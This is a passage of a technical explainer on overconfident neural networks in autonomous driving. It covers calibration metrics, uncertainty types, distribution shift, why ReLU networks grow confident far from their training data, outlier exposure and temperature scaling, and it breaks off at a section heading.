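# Overconfident neural networks and the use of their confidence in autonomous driving

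## What a confidence score is and where a driving system uses one

A neural network that classifies images gives each input a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that engineers read as the probability that the class is right. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct, and underconfident when it is lower. Either error matters in an automated vehicle because other software uses the confidence to determine what counts as an obstacle and how fast to drive.

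Suppose a car enters fog and its camera network labels the lane ahead "road clear" with confidence 0.99. The planning software uses this score to choose a speed. If 99 of every 100 such labels are right in similar fog, the planner can weigh a 1% chance of an obstacle against the disadvantages of braking. But if engineers measured that accuracy on sunny roads, the score is little help in estimating the risk in this fog. Even on sunny roads, the score may not match how often the labels are right, because it starts as a by-product of arithmetic in the network's last layer.

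### From raw scores to a probability

The last layer of a classifier yields one raw score per class, a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) and most later work use that largest value as the network's confidence. It depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, "clear" and "blocked", the confidence is 0.90 if the logit for "clear" is 2.2 higher than the logit for "blocked", and 0.99 if it is 4.6 higher. Training on labelled examples raises the logit of the correct class, but the formula for confidence does not include how often the network's predictions are correct.

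Some tasks call for a quantity instead of a class, for instance the distance to the car in front. A regression network for such a task can output two numbers, a mean $\mu(x)$ as its best estimate and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ as its uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, train both outputs with one loss, which for a true value $y$ is

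$$L = \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

A larger variance shrinks the first term and raises the second. If the estimate misses by 2 metres, the loss is 1.19 with a standard deviation of 2 metres, 7.31 with an overconfident 0.5 metres, and 2.32 with an underconfident 10 metres. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so over many examples the network learns to predict the typical squared error for similar inputs. Training requires the measured distances but no labels for the uncertainty.

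### Calibration and how to score it

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches the frequency of correct answers: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

For regression, calibration applies to intervals. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of uncertainty methods for driving perception, requires that four in five of the intervals a network gives at the 80% level contain the true value. For both classification and regression, the probability is defined over a population of inputs, so calibration depends on the driving conditions as well as the network. A network can be calibrated for Phoenix in June but not for a foggy morning elsewhere.

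A test set holds few predictions at any exact confidence, so testers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of those predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. The plot follows the diagonal for a calibrated network and falls below it for an overconfident one. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may be based on only five images.

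Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, it averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence and weights each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here are 100 invented predictions in two bins:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Gap |
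|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The largest single gap, 0.15, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

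The choice of bins affects the ECE. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, that bin would be underconfident by 0.05 and the ECE would still be 0.11, because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the two errors would partly cancel and the ECE would be 0.07. ECE also depends only on the top class. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two networks that label an image "no creature" with the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". The two outputs count the same in ECE, although a self-driving car might have good reason to act differently on them. ECE is also an average, so a low value can hide a small group of dangerous errors.

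Researchers therefore report other scores beside it. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. With two classes, a wrong answer at confidence 0.70 has a negative log-likelihood of 1.20 and a Brier score of 0.49, while a wrong answer at 0.99 has 4.61 and 0.98. Because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, whereas the squared difference never exceeds 1. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that their expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one, so exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse.

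A proper score also reflects how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure. Suppose the 100 predictions in the table all have confidences of exactly 0.95 or 0.70. If we treat each confidence as the probability that the predicted label is right, the Brier score is 0.20. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.70 with 0.65 lowers the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only to 0.19. The rest of the Brier score comes from right and wrong answers that share the same confidence, and changing the two values cannot separate them.

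### Calibration, ranking and novelty

Separating correct predictions from wrong ones by confidence requires the correct ones to rank higher. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. The table contains 74 correct and 26 wrong predictions, which make 1,924 correct-wrong pairs. The correct prediction has higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties in 940, so the AUROC is 0.59. Changing the confidences to 0.80 and 0.65 makes them perfectly calibrated but leaves the AUROC at 0.59.

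Pavlovic gives an extreme case in which seven of ten pictures show cats and a network answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. The network would be useless behind a confidence gate, a rule that lets a system act only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. A gate with a minimum confidence of 0.6 would pass all ten answers, including the three errors, and one with a minimum of 0.8 would pass none. Conversely, if a network gives every error a lower confidence than every correct answer, halving all its confidences preserves that ranking but ruins its calibration.

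Detecting novel inputs is a different task from detecting misclassifications, but papers measure both with AUROC, so a reported value of 0.95 means little unless the reader knows which task it describes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes the procedure for novel inputs. The tester collects uncertainty scores for familiar inputs, labelled 0, and for inputs from another dataset, labelled 1, then moves a threshold across the scores. The ROC curve plots the share of novel inputs caught at each threshold against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. The labels record where an input came from, not whether the network classified it correctly. A network may recognise a car in light snow even though its training set contained no snow, and may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian on a clear day in a familiar street.

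### Noise, lack of knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers also want to know why a prediction is uncertain, because the remedy depends on the cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not remove it. *The Road to Safety* lists sensor noise, hidden objects, distance, rain, fog and snow as its causes in driving. A vehicle can respond by slowing down or stopping somewhere safe. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and suitable data would reduce it. Manchingal illustrates the two kinds with roulette. The outcome of a single spin has aleatoric uncertainty because no one can predict it, even when the odds are known. A player who must choose among wheels without knowing how each works also faces epistemic uncertainty.

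One softmax output cannot separate the two. Imagine many versions of a network, all of which fit the training data about equally well, and average their outputs for one image. If every version gives 0.5 to "clear" and 0.5 to "blocked", the average is 0.5. If half the versions give 1 to "clear" and the other half give 1 to "blocked", the average is again 0.5. The common formula tells these cases apart by means of entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

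$$\text{total (entropy of the average)} = \text{aleatoric (average entropy)} + \text{epistemic (the rest)}$$

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, all of it aleatoric when the versions agree on 0.5 and all of it epistemic when they contradict each other.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use each term for several different quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, can refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data or the average entropy of the model's own predictions, and these can differ. Kendall and Gal expect epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, to rise on inputs unlike the training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* considers that expectation misleading and shows that the formula only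 estimates the reducible part, sometimes very inaccurately. Fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty. It hides things from the camera, which more training data can't fix, and it may also be rare in the training set, a problem that more foggy images would solve.

The second problem with fog is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers trained a network on and the data it receives in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two main kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime images runs at night or encounters more fog than its designers expected. In a semantic shift, the labels change, typically because a new class appears. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving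 Corner Cases* (2025) applies the same division to rare driving situations. A semantic case has a strange object in an otherwise normal-looking scene, while a covariate case has a changed overall appearance.

Both kinds produce out-of-distribution inputs, but they affect a confidence score differently. A pedestrian in fog still belongs to one of the network's classes, so the network can classify it correctly, and a lower confidence can be accurate. If an animal belongs to none of the classes, softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among them, even though they are all wrong.

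### Where the number enters a driving system

Most published designs divide driving into a chain of modules. Hodge and colleagues call the stages sense, understand, decide and act. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, which documents the default design of an open-source driving system, describes the modules that carry out these stages. Cameras, radars and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data, and localization places the vehicle on a map. Perception then detects objects, tracks them from frame to frame and predicts where they will go. Planning picks a route and a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

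A driving system first uses confidence at detection. *lidar_centerpoint*, Autoware's documentation for an earlier release of a lidar detector, states that the software ignores every detected object that scores below 0.4, so a pedestrian scored at 0.39 would never reach the planner from this detector. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed object is compared with a needless stop. The detector passes on the remaining scores in a field named "existence_probability", but the documentation specifies that the field holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". Downstream software that treats the score as a probability would be assuming that it is calibrated, which the documentation does not establish.

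Autoware's tracker also filters objects. By default it does not publish tentative ones, which have lower confidence. The next step is fusion, which merges information from several sensors. Bóka, Lindenmaier and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Sensor Model-Based Object Existence Probability Fusion*, develop a way to combine the probabilities that an object exists. Calibration matters here because combining overconfident probabilities can magnify the error. Suppose two sensors each give an object a probability of 0.9, and the software treats them as independent and starts from even odds. It multiplies the odds, 9 × 9 = 81, and gets a probability of 0.988. If the correct figure for each sensor is 0.7, the same rule should have given 0.84. Each sensor understated the chance of a false object by a factor of three, and the fused figure understates it by a factor of about thirteen. The independence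 assumption is also doubtful when the same fog degrades two cameras.

A forecaster adds weights for the paths a road user might take. It may give 0.8 to a cyclist going straight on and 0.2 to a left turn, with a variance around each path. Some of the uncertainty is lost before this stage, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes several ways to keep it. Designers can pass the perception network's internal features straight to the forecaster, bypass error-prone steps such as tracking, or pass on explicit probabilities. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) extends the last approach to planning. Its modules pass on the probabilities of each road user's intent, the spread of the forecasts and the error in the vehicle's own position, and the planner uses them to compute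 a safe region that adapts to the current uncertainty. However, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner that uses such inputs may be sensitive to their miscalibration.

A driving system can also change its behaviour based on confidence. Guo and colleagues propose that a car should rely more on other sensors for braking when its detection network has low confidence about an obstacle. A confidence gate goes further by triggering a fallback when confidence is too low. The vehicle then slows, stops, hands control to a driver or asks a remote person for help.

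An end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to a trajectory, which removes most of these uses of confidence scores. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, a development roadmap, describes a version with no separate traffic light or lane detection, in which the network represents lights and lanes only implicitly in its internal features. Such a system has no "road clear, 0.99" to threshold, fuse or audit. A designer can still attach a confidence to the trajectory as a whole, or check the trajectory from outside. The roadmap proposes an outside check, a "safety guardian" that compares the planned path with the output of separate perception modules, which can draw on lidar and radar. Those modules may themselves be learned networks, in which case the check brings confidence scores back into the system.

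### The operational design domain

The developer of a driving system sets its operational design domain in advance. This domain comprises the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the system is designed. Hodge and colleagues write that no one can assume the safety guarantees hold outside it. Who carries out the fallback depends on the system's level of automation, as defined by the standards body SAE. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 both drive only under limited conditions. At Level 3, a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system must not rely on a human to do so, and therefore needs a safe response of its own, such as the minimal risk maneuvers for which Autoware has dedicated software.

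The design domain and the training data have different boundaries, so a car can obey every limit its developer set and still meet out-of-distribution inputs. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may fail to recognise the sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. Similarly, a visibility rule can keep the car out of dense fog regardless of the camera network's confidence in "road clear". The rule may well permit thin fog, where the car's speed can depend on the network's confidence of 0.99.

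## Why networks give high confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Networks often give one class nearly all the probability on an unfamiliar input, although softmax could split it evenly among the classes. One cause is the training loss, which keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the predictions are right. Another is that many networks extend the trends they learned in straight lines beyond the training data. The most important cause for a strange object on a road is that the network may discard the features that make it strange before it computes any score.

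### Training raises confidence after accuracy stops improving

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood computed on the training examples. With two classes, if the logit of the correct class exceeds the other by $d$, the loss for that example is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. At $d = 2$ the confidence is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. At $d = 4$ they are 0.98 and 0.018, and at $d = 8$ they are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The prediction is correct in all three cases, but the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows and never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every logit difference and lowers the loss on every example, without changing any predicted class.

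Overconfidence raises the loss on new images. Suppose a two-class network gets 90 of 100 test images right and has the same logit gap $d$ on all of them. The average test loss is lowest, at 0.33, when $d$ is 2.2 and the confidence is 0.90. If further training raises $d$ to 6, the confidence rises to 0.998 and the test loss to 0.60, while accuracy stays at 90%.

Guo and colleagues observed something close to this in a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the negative log-likelihood on the same images got worse. In their reading, the training that made the network more accurate also made its probabilities less reliable.

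Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks one feature at a time. Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, tended to reduce classification error but raise the expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics of the training data, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration even well past the value that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation based on the loss, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, although they say they cannot claim causality.

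Before any correction, the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, against 4.9% for LeNet, an older five-layer design. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the difference was small, 4.6% against 3.0%. Two large networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. The lowest ECE, 0.4%, was on photographs of house numbers, where the network misclassified only 2% of images. A network that is right 98% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than two percentage points on average, so a low ECE on an easy task is weak evidence of good calibration.

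These results are for image classifiers from 2017, and some newer pretrained networks start out underconfident. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the figures do not measure how the networks behave on unfamiliar images.

### Straight lines away from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. They can also have convolutional layers, shortcut connections and the usual kinds of pooling.

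For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of logits, and $V$ and $a$ depend only on the pattern. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so $f$ is piecewise affine, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions with one linear formula in each.

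Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which traces a ray from the origin. Every region is convex, meaning that the straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can never return. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$, and the confidence in that class is

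$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\left(\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x \;+\; a_k - a_l\right)}}$$

For the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, each exponent falls in proportion to $\alpha$, so every term of the sum shrinks towards zero and $p_k$ tends to 1. This fails on rays where two classes tie exactly and in regions where two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

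Suppose that in the last region the logit for "clear" exceeds the logit for "blocked" by $0.5\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 4$ the difference is 1 and the confidence in "clear" is 0.73. At $\alpha = 20$ the difference is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999, although the network has no more evidence than at 4. Its confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the two classes, not on its distance from the nearest training example. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, only increases the $\alpha$ at which the network reaches a given confidence. With a constant of 2, the confidence reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 38$.

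A different uncertainty score may not help either. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) studied what happens to four common scores when a single input value grows without limit, as a faulty sensor reading might. The scores were the largest softmax output, the entropy of the prediction, and two measures of disagreement among several networks. If every logit in the final region depends on the growing value, each score settles to a constant, because the softmax outputs it is computed from saturate.

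The result also covers ensembles and networks that randomly switch off units at test time to obtain varied predictions. If three of five separately trained networks become certain of "clear" and the other two of "blocked", their average confidence in "clear" stays at 0.6 whether the input is ten or a thousand times too large. That at least signals a problem, but if all five agree, the measured uncertainty settles at zero. The theorem does not determine which happens. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty for most methods, but much less of this in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

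Part of this argument does not apply to newer architectures that use layer normalization. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalization keeps the logits bounded because it rescales the activations separately for each input. Batch normalization does not bound them, because its scale comes from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a theory that approximates very wide networks. In that theory, a single layer normalization keeps the output bounded for any training set, however far the input is from it. The bound may still be high enough to allow near-certain confidence, since a logit difference of 9 is enough for a confidence of 0.9999.

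### What happens on real images

The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1, so a camera cannot produce an input infinitely far away. To test the effect in practice, they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the results to valid pixel values, and the confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of them. With a factor of 8, clipping leaves almost nine in ten pixel values at the maximum, so the images look a little like badly overexposed photographs and are not typical of what a camera sees on a road.

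Their tests on ordinary photographs from other datasets are more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images. On house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, it averaged 0.80, whereas spreading its confidence evenly across the classes would have given 0.10. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers. Results depended on the pair of datasets. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.49 on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so inputs that resembled the training data were harder to reject.

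Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute the general view that networks become extremely confident on unfamiliar inputs. On eight image and text datasets, they measured how easily a small separate model could distinguish the test data from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions came to one constant output, the best guess for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training set. Regression networks showed the same effect, and their predicted variance grew as the test data differed more from the training data.

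They explain this through the features, the internal values that a network computes before its last layer. Unfamiliar images tended to produce features that matched the later layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The remaining signal came mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while noise, rotation or a change of style keeps an image's pixel values within their normal range.

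The finding is encouraging for driving, but it has limits. Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, in which the correct answer remains one of the known classes, and they found exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. The constant gives low confidence only if the training labels are balanced. If 95% of the training frames show a clear road, a network that falls back on the constant answers "clear" with confidence 0.95. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that when a network predicts quantities, a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong value because it arouses less suspicion.

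Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their data by design. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that fade with the distance between the input and a stored training example:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every stored example, all the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. For example, with two classes, one stored example and a logit difference of $10e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, the confidence is 0.98 at distance 1, 0.55 at distance 2 and 0.50 at distance 3. Hein and colleagues call obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

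Distance between images is hard to define. A photograph of a pedestrian may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of an empty pavement than to one of the same pedestrian two steps to the left. Designers therefore prefer to measure distance between learned features, which works only if the network gives unfamiliar objects features that differ from those of its training data.

### Feature collapse

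Neural networks often don't give high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. When they do, one possible reason is that the network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same location in its feature space, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls "feature collapse".

Ordinary training allows this because the loss rewards only features that help tell the known classes apart. For example, a network might learn to distinguish cars from pedestrians using images in which pedestrians are always tall and narrow and cars always low and wide. Shape alone is enough to separate them, so the network may ignore surface and movement. A rolled-up carpet standing at the kerb then gets the same features as a pedestrian. Worse, a flat grey sheet of metal in the lane may get the same features as empty road.

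If a new object has the same features as a known one, everything computed from those features is also the same, including the softmax output, the distance to the training data in feature space and any recalibrated confidence. No later step can then tell the two objects apart. This can happen even if the new object's pixels are ordinary and it is not far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Feature collapse therefore explains a confident "road clear" in front of an unknown obstacle better than runaway logits do.

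van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and a marked point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They also tested models that place a Gaussian process on the features. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples, so it should notice novelty if the features preserve it. One such model classified CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling those photographs from house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. A version that had to preserve distances approximately reached 0.959, at 95.7% accuracy.

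The problem is probably smaller for ordinary classifiers than that contrast suggests. The two versions used different architectures, and van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the training objective of these models encourages collapse. A second model of the same type scored 0.876 without the constraint. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0.85 on the same pair of datasets using plain softmax confidence. So collapse is usually partial, and many unfamiliar images still get distinguishable features.

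Engineers can check for feature collapse by estimating how densely the training examples fill each part of the feature space. An unfamiliar input that has collapsed onto a familiar one has the same density, so a test set whose densities do not overlap with those of familiar data contains no collapsed inputs, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains. This check covers only the objects in the test set, and the next unknown object may still collapse. A more direct remedy is to design networks that preserve distances between inputs. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) revives the radial basis function idea and penalises features that fail to respond to changes in the input.

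### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Another approach keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the network on examples for which its confidence should be low. The methods differ mainly in where those examples come from, and therefore in how much a developer must guess about the unfamiliar inputs the network will encounter.

In Hein and colleagues' first method, CEDA, half of each training batch is ordinary labelled images and half is noise images. On the noise images, the loss penalises the network's confidence in the class it rates most likely. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. Their second method, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains on that image instead. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks,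 for which the lowest possible value is 0.10.

| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Neither method harmed accuracy, and ACET fixed a weakness that CEDA left largely unaddressed. But neither method changed confidence on photographs of other objects or of classrooms. Training on noise lowers a network's confidence on images that lack natural structure, and an image of an unknown animal on a road has that structure. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled-up noise, although the median scaling factor needed rose from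 8 to 45.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replace the noise with a large collection of real images from outside the known classes. They fine-tune a trained classifier $f$ on the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled images $x$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ over the classes and the network's output on an outlier $x'$. Unlike the first term, it encourages the network to keep features that separate outliers from the known classes.

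The gains were large on images that were not used in either kind of training. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier also wrongly flagged 35% of familiar ones. Outlier exposure cut this false alarm rate to 9.5%. For Places365, a dataset of photographed scenes, the rate fell from 64% to 28%, which would still be far too high for a vehicle.

Developers do not need to predict exactly which unfamiliar inputs a network will meet, but their choice of training outliers matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Artificial images from a generative network also worked less well than real ones. The variety of outliers mattered more than the number of images. Detection by a CIFAR-10 classifier improved when they raised the number of outlier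 classes from 10 to 30, but barely improved beyond 50, and 50,000 images worked almost as well as a far larger set.

They also warn that a network may find an easy cue that separates the ordinary images from the outliers. In driving, a developer who used photographs of sofas in living rooms as outliers might train a network to recognise living rooms instead of unfamiliar objects. Training it to give low confidence for a sofa on a motorway would probably take images of odd objects on roads, which developers lack.

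A third option adds a class for "none of these" and trains it on the outliers. The logit of an ordinary extra class grows linearly, as the others do, so a known class can still have a larger logit far from the data. Rashid and colleagues prevent this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights. In the earlier example, let "blocked" have a logit of 0, "clear" a logit of $0.5\alpha - 1$ and the new class a logit of $0.05\alpha^2 - 5$. At $\alpha = 4$ the confidence in "clear" is 0.73. At $\alpha = 20$ the extra logit is 15 and the logit for "clear" is 9, so the confidence in "clear" drops to 0.002. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every ray.

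They tested this guarantee separately from performance on realistic images. On random inputs 10,000 times larger than normal, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure accepted every unfamiliar input, and theirs accepted none. On six more realistic test sets, the standard network accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images, compared with 12% for outlier exposure, 5.7% for an ordinary extra class and 6.0% for their squared version. The squares therefore solved the problem of extreme inputs but made no clear difference on the realistic images, where the benefit came from the 300,000 outlier images that all three methods used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less effective than training for an even split over the known classes, so the ranking of the two seems to depend on the details of training.

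An extra class can also take probability from objects that the network should recognise. Rashid and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe corruption. ECE rose most for the standard network, less for the one with an ordinary extra class, and least for the one trained with outlier exposure. The likely reason is that a corrupted image resembles an outlier. For the same reason, a network with an extra class may assign a pedestrian in fog to "none of these".

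## Rescaling confidence after training

Recalibration uses held-out labelled data to adjust a trained network's confidence without changing the network. It takes far less computation than retraining. Rescaling the confidence by a single number often removes most of the calibration error on data that resemble the held-out set. In other conditions the same number may not help, or may make calibration worse, because engineers choose it to fit the network's mistakes on one set of images.

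### Temperature scaling

The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 4 for "car", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "pedestrian". At $T = 1$ the logits stay the same and the confidence in "car" is 0.94. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. At $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.997. The prediction is "car" every time, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change a network's accuracy.

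To choose $T$, engineers set aside labelled images that the network did not see in training, run the network on them once and store the logits. They then look for the temperature with the lowest average negative log-likelihood, where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser to fit $T$, which takes a fraction of a second. The loss is the same one that made the network overconfident during training, but the network gets some of the held-out images wrong, and a single parameter is unlikely to overfit them. The two-class network from the previous section gets 90 of 100 images right with a logit gap of 6 on all 100, so its confidence is 0.998. The held-out loss is lowest at $T = 2.73$, which reduces the gap to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90.

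*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that there is exactly one best temperature as long as the held-out set contains at least one error. At that temperature, the average loss expected from the scaled probabilities equals the average loss on the held-out labels. If the set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the method pushes every confidence towards 1. A small set can easily contain no errors by chance. For example, a network that misclassifies 2% of images has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of them. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which prevents this problem but also stops engineers from correcting a network that really is underconfident.

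With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of images by confidence, so the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can change slightly.

### More flexible corrections

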